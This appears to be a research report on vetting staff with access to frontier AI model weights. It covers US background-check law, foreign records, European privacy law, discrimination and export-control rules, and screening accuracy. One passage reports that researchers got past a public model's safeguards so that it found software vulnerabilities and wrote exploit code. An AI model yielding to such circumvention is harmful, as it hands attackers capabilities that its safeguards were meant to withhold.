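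The California Civil Rights Department specifies that the exemption applies only if the law places the duty to run the check on the employer or its agent, so a law that tells a licensing board to run it does not count. Even an exempt employer may not consider arrests that did not lead to a conviction, and must still follow much of the later procedure. ICRAA's exemption from the seven-year limit is even narrower, and applies only if a government regulator explicitly requires the employer to look for the older records.

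Following RAND's security levels or the EU Code of Practice does not meet these tests, because neither is a US federal, state or local law. California's SB 53 is a harder case, because a developer that promised background checks in the framework it must publish and follow could argue that state law now required them. A court might be reluctant to let a company create its own exemption, and the argument would still not satisfy ICRAA, because no regulator would have explicitly asked for the old records.

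A statutory duty to screen people with weight access would change this if it were drafted with the exemptions in mind. The statute would have to place the duty on the developer, identify the jobs it covered, and have a regulator specify that the check should include convictions more than seven years old. The developer could then ask Calder about her record at the start, and its vendor could report the fraud conviction, though the developer would still need her consent under the FCRA. The statute would also give an outside reviewer a fixed standard to test against, instead of each developer's own choices.

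### Whether ICRAA blocks counterintelligence checks

Tom Lyons (2026) argued in *Stealth Stealing*, his written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April, that ICRAA in effect prevents companies from checking whether a foreign government has a hold over their staff. Lyons is a former CIA officer and a co-founder of the 2430 Group, which helps companies counter economic espionage. He objects that the law requires disclosure and consent and lets candidates see the finished report, when nobody should show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it is about. He asked Congress to override the state law and give technology companies federal authority to run these checks.

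The worry is reasonable. If an intelligence service sent Calder to apply, she could tick the box and give the service the report. The service would learn which of her foreign contacts the investigators had found and which parts of her cover story had held up, and could prepare the next applicant accordingly. The findings alone could be useful to a spy, though ICRAA offers some protection because the California Civil Code lets vendors withhold the sources they used only for the report, except in a lawsuit.

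Even so, with Calder's written consent, a developer can legally pay a specialist firm to look into her foreign business interests, and it can still decide not to hire her. It cannot do the check in secret. Lyons does not mention the seven-year limit, which may be a bigger obstacle because consent does not lift it. ICRAA applies the limit to "any other adverse information" as well as to criminal records, so a firm might have to leave out a payment that Calder took from a foreign military university eight years ago.

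ICRAA places far fewer requirements on checks that a developer carries out itself. It defines an agency as someone who supplies reports to third parties for money, which a developer's own security team does not do. California's *Civil Code section 1786.53* requires an employer that gathers public records itself to give the candidate copies within seven days, unless she has waived the right. But it defines public records as those of arrests, indictments, convictions, civil court cases, tax liens and unpaid judgments, so an analyst's notes on Calder's co-authors, travel or foreign investments do not count. Justia's *2010 California Code* (2010) includes a section stating that ICRAA is not intended to change existing law on background investigations that employers conduct without an agency.

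A developer with its own counterintelligence staff can therefore do much of what Lyons wants without sending Calder a report. It would still have to comply with laws against discrimination by national origin and citizenship, and it might not be able to keep its file secret. California's general privacy law has applied fully to job applicants since 2023 and lets them ask larger companies for the personal information those companies hold on them. Small companies are at a disadvantage because few can afford their own investigators and they depend on the outside firms that ICRAA covers.

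The law also makes an exception for suspected misconduct. Under section 1786.16, an employer that suspects someone of wrongdoing can commission a report on them without telling them, getting their consent or sending them a copy. If its logs showed Calder copying files at night, the developer could hire an outside firm to investigate her in secret. The U.S. Code has a similar exception, which also covers investigations into whether staff followed an employer's existing written policies. After acting against the employee, the employer only has to give them a summary, which can leave out the sources.

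Under the federal exception, a developer whose written policy required staff to declare foreign income could investigate compliance without first having evidence against anyone. California's exception requires suspicion of wrongdoing, and having relatives or a former employer in China is not wrongdoing. Lyons's argument therefore holds for checks that outside firms carry out on candidates and employees whom nobody suspects. These checks are the most likely to catch a recruited insider before a theft.

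Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) repeats his point more cautiously, saying that ICRAA's requirements "can prevent" such checks. It suggests the government could keep the sensitive findings and send developers only a recommendation about access, or Congress could override the state's procedures for a few defined AI jobs.

Overriding ICRAA alone would not give Lyons all the secrecy he wants. Under the FCRA, a developer would still have to give Calder a copy of an outside firm's report before rejecting her because of it. The FCRA has a national security exception to this rule, but only federal agencies can use it.

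## Checking staff abroad and people with foreign histories

A California background check works best on someone who has spent their whole adult life in the United States. Many AI researchers have lived elsewhere as adults, and frontier developers also employ people in Europe, where different laws limit what a personnel file may contain.

### How many people this affects

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Of the 217 researchers it studied, 50 came from China and 14 from India. Just Security dates the 70 percent figure to July 2023, but CSET chose the researchers by their papers from 2010 to 2021 and last checked where they worked in September 2022. Most were late in their careers or retired, and about 74 percent held university posts while they were publishing, so the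 figure is only a loose guide to who works at frontier developers now.

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) covers people who published at NeurIPS, a selective AI conference, in 2022, and sorts them by the country of their first degree. Of those at US institutions, 38 percent had a first degree from China and 37 percent from the United States, according to VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*, so more than three in five had probably spent several adult years abroad. The method misses some foreign histories. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of Ricky Wang, who grew up in China and worked on OpenAI's video model Sora. The method would count him as American because he studied at Berkeley.

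Those are the latest reliable figures from MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed. Just Security quotes newer figures that seem to come from *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, a page labelled version 3.0 on MacroPolo's archived website. The page uses data from 2025, although MacroPolo had announced that the site would carry no new work. It also gives the share of China-educated researchers who were working in China in 2019 as 16 percent, whereas *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives 37 percent. Sheehan co-wrote the original tracker.

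Sheehan and Zhuang also traced 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, 41 of them in companies. For people like these, US records cover at least six years, and a police certificate from China might cover little beyond their student days. Foreign records matter more for someone who arrived last year.

Nobody outside the developers knows how many of their staff have foreign histories, because company-level figures are not public. Rahman (2026) reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that the US government approved 219 people for H-1B skilled-worker visas at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. That count leaves out naturalised citizens, permanent residents, people on other visas and everyone who works abroad.

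The labs' offices abroad do research and engineering as well as sales. Google DeepMind has about 2,000 people in the United Kingdom, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. The same article quotes OpenAI's research chief as saying that the company's London staff would "own key components" of its frontier research. RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* reports that OpenAI employs about 200 people in London and has taken an office there for 544 people. Anthropic plans 200 more jobs in Dublin by 2027, in sales, engineering and finance, according to IDA Ireland's *Anthropic announces 200 new jobs in Ireland* (2026).

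Some of these jobs probably involve access to model weights. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* is for engineers to help run the training of its production models alongside colleagues in San Francisco. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Pre-training* is for work in Zurich on its next generation of models. Neither advertisement mentions a background check, though employers often leave that until later.

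### What foreign records can show

Suppose the San Francisco developer wants to hire an Indian researcher, Anil Rao, who studied in Delhi, Beijing and Paris and then worked in Toronto. No single register covers all four countries, so the developer would need four police certificates. Rao would have to apply for most of them himself and hand them over. Because asking for a certificate is a way of asking about convictions, the developer would have to make him a conditional offer first. It would also be safer to request certificates from everyone who has lived abroad, whatever their nationality.

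| Country | Who issues the certificate | Who can apply | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Local police | Citizens, and foreigners who lived there for at least 180 days | Details of any conviction, since police who find one refuse the certificate |
| India | Passport offices for Indian citizens, police or registration offices for foreigners | People who need it to work or live abroad, and foreigners who have lived in India | Possibly, records held by police in places the check did not cover |
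| France | The national criminal records office | Only the person concerned, of any nationality | Most suspended sentences, and most prison terms of two years or less |
| Canada | The Royal Canadian Mounted Police | Anyone who submits fingerprints | Pardoned convictions, and offences that local police never sent to the national database |

The French certificate is the easiest to misread. France keeps three versions of a person's criminal record. Courts see the fullest version, certain public bodies and employers in regulated fields see a shorter one, and the person can order only the shortest, called Bulletin 3. If a Paris court had given Rao a suspended 18-month sentence for fraud, his Bulletin 3 would normally be blank. A screening vendor could not find the conviction either, because it has no right to search the register. The Canadian check is stronger evidence of identity than the others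 because it matches fingerprints instead of a name and date of birth.

Forged certificates are a smaller problem than they used to be. All four countries and the United States now belong to the Apostille Convention, under which a government office attaches an apostille, a standard form confirming that a document's signature or seal is genuine. China joined in 2023 and Canada in 2024. The developer can ask Rao for certificates with apostilles, and can check many apostilles in online registers. But an apostille confirms only who issued a document, not whether the police searched properly.

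Police certificates do not show whether someone has worked for an intelligence service, owes money to a foreign official, has signed a contract with a military university or has relatives whom a government could threaten. The state that issues the certificate may also be the one the developer is worried about. If Chinese intelligence had recruited Rao in Beijing, the police there could still give him a genuine certificate and apostille.

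The developer can learn more from ordinary records. China's education ministry backs an online service that lets graduates share verified proof of their degrees, and universities elsewhere will usually confirm a degree if the graduate consents. Past employers may confirm dates and job titles. Sending someone to ask questions is harder, at least in China, where police raided the Beijing office of the American due-diligence firm Mintz Group in 2023 and detained five of its local staff.

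Some US universities routinely check for foreign ties. Under the University of Maryland's *Foreign Scholar Appointments*, staff review the CVs of scholars from certain countries and search open sources for links to foreign governments or to institutions on the Entity List, a US list of organisations subject to export restrictions. The scholar may not start work until the review is finished. Florida Atlantic University's *Screening Foreign Researchers Flowchart* adds a review of publications, funding and professional activities to the usual checks on education and past jobs, and includes a step for contacting the FBI. A private developer could run much the same checks using public sources.

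The results are hard to judge. CSET found that leading US researchers collaborated more with researchers in China than in any other foreign country, whatever their own background. A reviewer can therefore learn almost nothing about Rao from a Chinese co-author on his papers, and treating co-authorship as a warning would mean flagging a large part of the field. An undeclared salary from a Chinese university would be much rarer and more informative. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many of the high-profile US indictments of Chinese researchers collapsed on further investigation, which is a reason for caution even when an investigator thinks the signs are strong.

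### The law for staff employed in Europe

Article 10 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an employer in the European Union to handle criminal records only under the control of official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards for the person concerned. Consent alone is therefore not enough unless national law makes it so, as Irish law does for explicit consent. In France, the data-protection regulator lets an employer look at a candidate's Bulletin 3, an extract from the criminal record, where the job justifies it, but not keep a copy.

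The EU Code of Practice calls for background checks, but it probably doesn't give developers the legal authority to check criminal records, because it is not a law. A developer might cite the AI Act itself, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models, but that requirement doesn't mention criminal records or set safeguards for handling them. In a member state with strict rules on criminal records, a developer might have to meet the Code's measure with only identity, education and employment checks.

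The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU, and its Data Protection Act 2018 lists the conditions under which an employer may process criminal records. One is consent, which is unreliable when someone could lose the job by refusing. Another is preventing or detecting unlawful acts, which may suit a developer guarding trade secrets better.

Three kinds of British screening might seem to fit a job with access to model weights:

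- **Basic disclosure** is open to any employer whose candidate agrees. The certificate lists unspent convictions, meaning those that the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974 still requires a person to disclose if asked. Fuller certificates exist for jobs named in legislation, such as work with children, but AI research is not among them.
- **The Baseline Personnel Security Standard** is the government's minimum for its own staff and many contractors. It covers identity, the right to work, three years of employment history and unspent convictions, and asks candidates to account for long periods abroad. A private company can copy these steps, because the government publishes them. Outside government work, no official body confirms that the company followed them.
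- **National security vetting** leads to a clearance, and draws on records that private employers cannot see, including those of the Security Service, MI5. Neither a company nor an individual can simply apply. A government department or an approved contractor has to sponsor the person for a role that needs it, so a developer working only on its own commercial models would not normally qualify. Sponsors also usually expect several years' residence in the country, which would rule out many recent arrivals.

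Switzerland is outside the EU and has its own data-protection law. Its Code of Obligations lets an employer handle information about an employee only if it bears on their suitability for the job or is needed to carry out the employment contract. An employer would have good reason to ask someone with access to model weights for a criminal record extract, but might not have good reason to ask a salesperson at the same lab.

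### The same job in three cities

Ruth Calder, the hypothetical engineer with a nine-year-old fraud conviction from another US state, now applies for the same job in San Francisco, London and Zurich. She has never lived in Europe. The table shows what her file could lawfully contain in each city.

| | San Francisco | London | Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual criminal record check | Vendor's report, without convictions more than seven years old | Basic disclosure certificate, without spent convictions | Private extract from the Swiss register, which Calder orders |
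| Would it list her conviction? | No | No | Almost certainly not |
| Debts | Credit report, under the trade-secrets exception | Court judgments and insolvencies, if relevant | Extract from the debt-collection register, if relevant |
| Records from other countries | Certificates requested after the offer | Certificates, if the job justifies them | Certificates, if the job justifies them |
| What normally stays on file | The report, disclosure and consent | Often only the result and date | Only what the job makes necessary |

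The report is clear in all three cities, but for different reasons. In San Francisco the conviction is too old for the vendor to report. In London and Zurich the check covers a country where Calder has never lived, so it would be clear for almost any newcomer.

A careful employer in London or Zurich would notice this and ask for an American record. Calder can order a copy of her FBI record by submitting her fingerprints, and it may well list the conviction. The London office still could not lawfully reject her because of it. Her probation ended years ago, so British law would almost certainly treat the conviction as spent, even though a foreign court imposed it. The Zurich office might be able to reject her if it could show that fraud was relevant to the job. The San Francisco office would have to ignore the conviction even if it found out.

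If the developer then announced that all its staff were background-checked, the statement would be true of Calder in every city, whether the check was a search of US courts, a certificate from the wrong country, or a foreign certificate read together with an FBI record. An outside reviewer also couldn't compare the offices' checks by the length of their files. British guidance discourages employers from keeping criminal record certificates for longer than they need them, so a one-line note in London might record a more thorough check than a ten-page report in San Francisco.

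Thiergart and colleagues, who are drafting the strictest security standard for AI, list "screening equivalency standards for non-US citizens and international offices" among their open questions. They would have staff at every level of sensitivity complete a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the US government's clearance questionnaire. The employer would check the form against whatever private sources it can lawfully use, which differ from country to country.

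Equivalent vetting could mean running the same steps on everyone. That would be easy to audit, but the developer would know much less about Rao than about someone who had never left California. It could also mean reaching the same level of confidence about everyone. For people with foreign histories, that would take longer interviews and more documents, or tighter limits on their access until they had built up a record. The developer would then have to justify the different treatment under employment and data-protection laws that vary between its offices.

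## Nationality, export controls and licensing records

A US developer that treats staff with foreign histories differently must comply with two bodies of federal law that are in tension. Discrimination law limits choosing staff by citizenship or national origin. Export law sometimes requires a government licence before a company shares technology with a foreign person, meaning someone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident, refugee or asylee. Licences leave official records that might help an outsider check who can see a developer's most sensitive work, but they are much less useful for model weights, because no published export rule currently lists weights as a controlled item.

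### Citizenship and national origin in hiring

Section 1324b of title 8 of the U.S. Code forbids employers with four or more staff from discriminating by citizenship status when they recruit, hire or fire. It allows such discrimination where another law, a regulation, an executive order or a government contract requires it. The section protects almost exactly the people whom export law does not count as foreign, and the Commerce Department's definition of a foreign person refers to it.

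| Immigration status | Foreign person under export law? | Protected from citizenship discrimination in hiring by section 1324b? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | No | Yes |
| Permanent resident | No | Yes, unless they put off applying for citizenship |
| Refugee or asylee | No | Yes |
| Holder of a temporary work visa | Yes | No |

An employer can therefore obey both laws, but not by hiring only citizens to avoid export licences. That policy turns away permanent residents, refugees and asylees, who would not have needed a licence.

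Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers from discriminating by national origin in hiring, assignments and working conditions. A developer that kept everyone born in China away from its weights, including naturalised Americans, would almost certainly break it. Title VII has a national security exception, but it applies only when the government has imposed a security requirement under a statute or executive order and the person has not met it, usually in jobs that need a security clearance. A developer's own fear of espionage doesn't qualify, even if it is reasonable.

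Anil Rao, the hypothetical Indian researcher, has less protection if he is on a temporary visa, because section 1324b would not prohibit a developer from rejecting him for not being a citizen. Title VII would still prohibit the rejection if the real reason was his Indian origin. Federal courts in California have also applied section 1981, another civil-rights statute, to private employers that discriminate against non-citizens.

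In guidance published in April 2023, the Justice Department told employers who handle export-controlled technology that export laws do not require or authorise them to limit jobs to US citizens. It also advised them to keep questions about export status separate from Form I-9, which US employers use to confirm that a new hire is allowed to work.

The same month, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the department's claims that it had merged the two processes and made permanent residents show a foreign passport. Honda Aircraft paid about $45,000 in 2019 over job adverts that excluded people whom the export rules allow. In 2018 the law firm Clifford Chance paid $132,000 after it allowed only US citizens with no other nationality on a team reviewing military technical data. These sums are small for a frontier developer. The largest, General Motors's settlement, was little more than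 a year's salary for an engineer like Ruth Calder.

The Justice Department also sued SpaceX in August 2023, alleging that it had discouraged refugees and asylees from applying and refused to hire them. The department dropped the case in February 2025, and no court decided whether the allegations were true.

### How a deemed-export licence works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian technology with possible military uses. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the release counts as a "deemed export" under the regulations. It is treated as an export to the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency", according to the rule quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

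If Rao joined a San Francisco developer, showing him controlled technology would count as an export to India, even though he once lived in Beijing. If he had become a Canadian citizen while working in Toronto, it would instead count as an export to Canada. Once he got a US green card, it would no longer count as an export, even if his loyalties had not changed.

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military technology, are stricter because they apply to every citizenship a person has ever held. If a researcher gave up Chinese citizenship to become Canadian, the Commerce Department treats her only as Canadian, but the State Department, which administers ITAR, treats a release of technical data to her as an export to both Canada and China.

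Whether the company needs a licence depends on both the technology and the country. Just Security notes that exceptions let companies release some controlled technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Under ITAR, the State Department's policy is to refuse licences for them.

Each application covers one foreign person and includes a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the person will pass the technology on. The employer also supplies passport and visa details, describes the job and the exact technology, and explains how it will keep the person away from anything the licence does not cover. According to S&P Global (2026), the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments review applications. The regulations give the government 90 days to decide a case or refer it to the President, not counting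 time spent waiting for answers from the applicant. The employer must keep the person off the controlled work until the licence arrives.

The Commerce Department can attach conditions to its approval. It often requires the employer to follow a technology control plan, which is a set of written rules on who may see export-controlled technology and under what safeguards.

Since 2011, the petition for an H-1B and several other skilled-worker visas has included an export attestation. The employer certifies either that it needs no export licence to share its technology with the worker, or that it needs one and will keep the worker away from the technology until it has it. The employer signs the petition under penalty of perjury, so a developer should have a signed statement for each of its H-1B staff. At Anthropic, that could mean about two hundred statements.

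An attestation is weak evidence, though, because the employer ticks a box without giving its reasons, and the answer depends on the technology it had in mind when it signed. If it hired Rao to work on a customer product and later moved him to the team that trains its models, the answer might no longer be right. Foreign students who work for a developer for a year or more after graduating often don't need a petition from the employer, so there may be no attestation for them.

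### Export controls on model weights

The United States has published one rule that specifically controlled model weights, but never enforced it. The outgoing Biden administration issued this rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, it created a worldwide licence requirement for model weights that developers keep private, if training the model had taken more than 10^26 computing operations. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, records that companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule's provisions. That month, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it.

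The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this removed 4E091, the entry for model weights on the list of controlled items. The new rule mainly restricts chips and the data centres that rent computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It does not replace the entry for weights.

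Companies can generally share unlisted technology with their staff without a licence, although restrictions on certain users and uses still apply. A developer can therefore usually give a Chinese national on a work visa access to its weights without applying for a licence. It might hold licences for other work. For example, a company that designs its own AI chips may need them for some of its hardware engineers.

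The law is also unsettled on whether giving an employee the weights is a deemed export. Access to weights is probably a release of technology, according to Harvard Law Review, because the weights and architecture together make up the whole working model. The old list entry, 4E091, supports this view because the E marks technology rather than software.

But the definition of a deemed export excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people cannot easily read. A developer could argue that weights are closer to object code than to a blueprint, because they are billions of numbers that nobody reads either. If a court agreed, giving the weights to Rao in San Francisco would not be a deemed export, but sending them to an office in Zurich could still be an ordinary export.

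Even if export controls don't cover a model's weights, they may cover some of its output. Just Security gives the example of pre-release tests of whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks. The model's answers could contain controlled technology, which the developer would then have released to whoever ran the test. The developer cannot always know beforehand what the model will produce, or whether the civilian or military rules will apply to it. Just Security suggests excluding some foreign staff from these tests, rather than from all access to the models, and logging prompts and outputs.

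### The June 2026 directive

Commerce can also require a single company to get a licence by sending it a private "is informed" letter. It has regularly sent these letters to chip companies, and it sent one to Anthropic in June 2026.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was for selected organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

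On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, requiring the company to apply for a licence before exporting the two models. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reports that this covered any export, including a deemed export, "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". According to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

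Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and gave no details of the security concern. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, in the United States and abroad, so they lost access too, presumably including some who had helped build the models.

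Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, along with a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For the next four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could lawfully use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, the version built for the public.

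Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. His announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, specifically included deemed exports. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

Lawyers doubted that Commerce had the authority to impose the licence requirement. Lutnick cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation about military intelligence users in particular countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these grounds for a licence requirement that covers every foreign person in the world. It also cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which Commerce said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user never receives the code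 or its underlying technology. A bill pending in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought Commerce lacked that power. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

These objections are strongest for customers, who send questions and get answers without seeing the weights, and weaker for an engineer who can copy the weights, because she has the technology itself. A narrower order covering only foreign staff with access to the weights might therefore be easier to defend in court than the one Lutnick sent, though Commerce would still have to justify controlling the weights.

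The government may well act again. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models. He also told the committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. According to The Information, as cited by Just Security, officials had floated barring foreign employees of US developers from frontier models before the letter. Industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order on AI that the president signed on 2 June.

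To comply with an order like this, a developer must also know which of its staff are foreign persons. The developer has a Form I-9 for every employee in the United States, but refugees and asylees tick the same box on the form as people on temporary visas. If it used the forms to decide whom to cut off, it would also cut off refugees and asylees, whom export law treats like citizens.

The wording could cause mistakes too. Anthropic's public statement said the order covered "any foreign national", which in everyday English includes permanent residents, but Lutnick's term, "foreign person", excludes them. Section 1324b deals with hiring and firing rather than what staff may work on, so an employer that suspended a permanent resident's access by mistake might not break it, but one that dismissed her would.

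In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig advised employers that use the models to work out which foreign staff and contractors could reach them, including through software that sends requests to the models automatically. HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the episode so it could collect data on citizenship and nationality.

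### What a reviewer can learn from the records

An outside reviewer can learn very little from a developer's lack of export licences. The developer may have no foreign staff in sensitive jobs, it may have dozens who work with unlisted technology, or it may have failed to apply when it should have. A better sign of care would be a written analysis of how the developer classified its weights, or a reply from the Commerce Department, which classifies items at companies' request.

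The reviewer usually can't get licence records from the government. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to withhold licence applications and decisions from the public unless the Secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest, so a freedom-of-information request would normally fail. The department's published licensing statistics do not name applicants. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government does not publish "is informed" letters either. The public learned about Anthropic's letter because the company announced it. Another developer could be under a similar order without outsiders knowing.

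The confidentiality rule binds the government and does not stop a company from showing a reviewer its own file. The regulations require companies to keep export records for five years, a year longer than California requires for personnel records. If Rao's file contains a licence, the reviewer could see which technology it covers, what conditions Commerce set and when it expires, and could ask for proof that the developer kept Rao off the work until the licence arrived. The file also contains Rao's passport details and career history, so the developer might want to black out parts of it.

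A licence shows that Rao had permission, but not that he ever had access. Even if Commerce approved him to work on chip designs, he may never have opened them. He may also have access to the model weights, which aren't listed on the licence. To find out, the reviewer would have to compare the licence with the developer's access list and logs.

The agencies that review applications can consult intelligence records that no private employer can see, so their approval is some evidence that they found nothing alarming about Rao. But they were judging the risk of releasing a particular technology to him under particular conditions. They don't publish what they checked, and he may have changed since.

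A technology control plan is usually more informative than a licence, because it sets out a procedure the reviewer can test. According to Just Security, BIS looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. The reviewer could learn from a good plan which jobs the developer considers sensitive, what screening each one needs and who approves access. They could then pick several names from the access list and ask for each person's screening record. The self-evaluations might be the most useful part, since they should record times the procedure failed.

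The screening in a plan can consist only of confirming a person's immigration status and checking their name against the government's lists of restricted people and organisations. This would catch someone already under sanctions, but probably not a recruited insider.

Just Security proposes stricter vetting for more sensitive jobs. Most staff would get only the simple checks. People who use unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would also have their "substantive contacts" reviewed. This term from ITAR covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties there. The few who could move the weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the most scrutiny, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

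A review of contacts examines people's conduct rather than their nationality, and under ITAR nationality alone does not bar someone from access. But the review would still most affect people with family in the listed countries. A researcher who phones her parents in Shanghai every week has continuing contact with Chinese nationals. If the developer removed her for that alone, she might have a good claim of national-origin discrimination. The developer would do better to ask everyone with access to the weights the same questions.

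A technology control plan can also leave out most of the people whose vetting matters. Export law does not require a developer to have a plan unless a licence calls for one, and a plan written only for export compliance covers only foreign persons. Calder, a US citizen, would not appear in the plan or in any licence file, even though she has a fraud conviction and can copy the weights. Rao would no longer be covered once he got his green card. Even if the export records were all in order, the reviewer would not learn from them how the developer vets its American engineers.

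The June episode at Anthropic should have left better evidence than an ordinary licence file. The company had to identify its foreign staff and cut off their access at short notice, and two weeks later it could restore part of that access. A reviewer could ask for the list it used on 12 June and a record of when its systems removed each person, then compare both with the full list of people who could reach the models. That would show whether Anthropic could find and remove everyone it needed to, including contractors. In its two public statements, Anthropic doesn't explain how it identified and removed people, or whether foreign engineers lost access to the weights as well as to the working models.

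## How accurate commercial background checks are

When a developer vets a US citizen such as Ruth Calder, the hypothetical engineer, its main outside evidence about her past is the report it buys from a screening vendor. Vendors build these reports mostly by matching names and dates of birth to court records, so a vendor can attach a stranger's conviction to Calder or miss one of her own. Researchers have measured both kinds of error only among people with criminal records, so the error rate for AI staff is unknown.

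### How a vendor builds a report

Suppose Calder's fraud conviction is four years old, so a vendor in California is allowed to report it. An Ohio court convicted her under an earlier surname, and she left Ohio off her application.

Once she has consented, the vendor looks up her Social Security number in commercial databases drawn from sources such as credit applications. The vendor uses the other names and addresses linked to the number to decide where to search. If her old surname and Ohio address appear, a careful vendor will search Ohio's courts under both names. But the vendor may not know to search there if she never opened an account in Ohio.

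Many vendors also search a national commercial database of court and prison records. This is quick, but some courts supply no data and others supply it late, so the vendor should confirm any match with the court. Search Systems' *Who Holds What in California* notes that the state has no single public search of all its superior courts' case files, so a vendor that checks only San Francisco will miss a case in San Mateo County, just to the south. Federal courts need a separate search. Economic espionage is a federal crime, and prosecutors often bring trade-secret cases in federal court, so a developer that bought only county searches could miss the convictions most relevant to protecting model weights.

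When a search finds a Ruth Calder, the vendor has to decide whether she is the applicant. According to iprospectcheck's *Los Angeles Superior Court Removes Birthdate from Court Case Searches*, industry standards require at least two matching details before a vendor reports a criminal record. But the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that enforces the FCRA, explained in *Fair Credit Reporting; Background Screening* (2024) that vendors use different details, databases and matching rules. Two vendors could therefore follow their own procedures correctly and still give different reports on Calder.

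The vendor confirms jobs and degrees by contacting employers and universities or searching databases they contribute to. Many employers confirm only dates and a job title. A start-up that has closed can't confirm anything, so the vendor may accept pay slips from the candidate, which are easier to fake.

Vendors often sum up each search in the finished report with a single word, such as "clear". "Clear" means the vendor found nothing it could report in the places it searched.

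### Where errors come from

Common names cause both false matches and missed records. A vendor that matches records loosely may attribute someone else's conviction to a candidate, while one that matches strictly may miss the candidate's own conviction because a court clerk mistyped their date of birth. These errors could affect AI staff more than most workers because many of them have Chinese names, and names written with different Chinese characters often look identical in the Roman alphabet.

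Other errors come from incomplete or outdated records. The CFPB described reports that mention a criminal charge but not its dismissal, and reports that list one conviction twice, making the person look like a repeat offender. Some reports include cases that a court has since sealed or expunged, which can happen when a vendor relies on an old copy of the data. Even if one vendor corrects a mistake, it may still appear in reports from the hundreds of other companies that sell them.

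### The New Jersey study

*The Problem with Criminal Records* (Lageson and Stewart, 2024) compared private background checks with official state records for 101 people in New Jersey. The state's records are linked to fingerprints and list each person's arrests, charges and case outcomes. For each person, the researchers ordered a report from a regulated vendor, the kind an employer would use, and ran a search on an unregulated "people search" service. They also interviewed participants about how errors in the private checks affected them.

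A background check contains a false positive when it includes a charge the person does not have, and a false negative when it leaves out a charge the person has.

| Share of participants with | Regulated vendor | Unregulated service |
|---|---|---|
| At least one false positive | 60% | 50% |
| At least one false negative | 90% | 92% |

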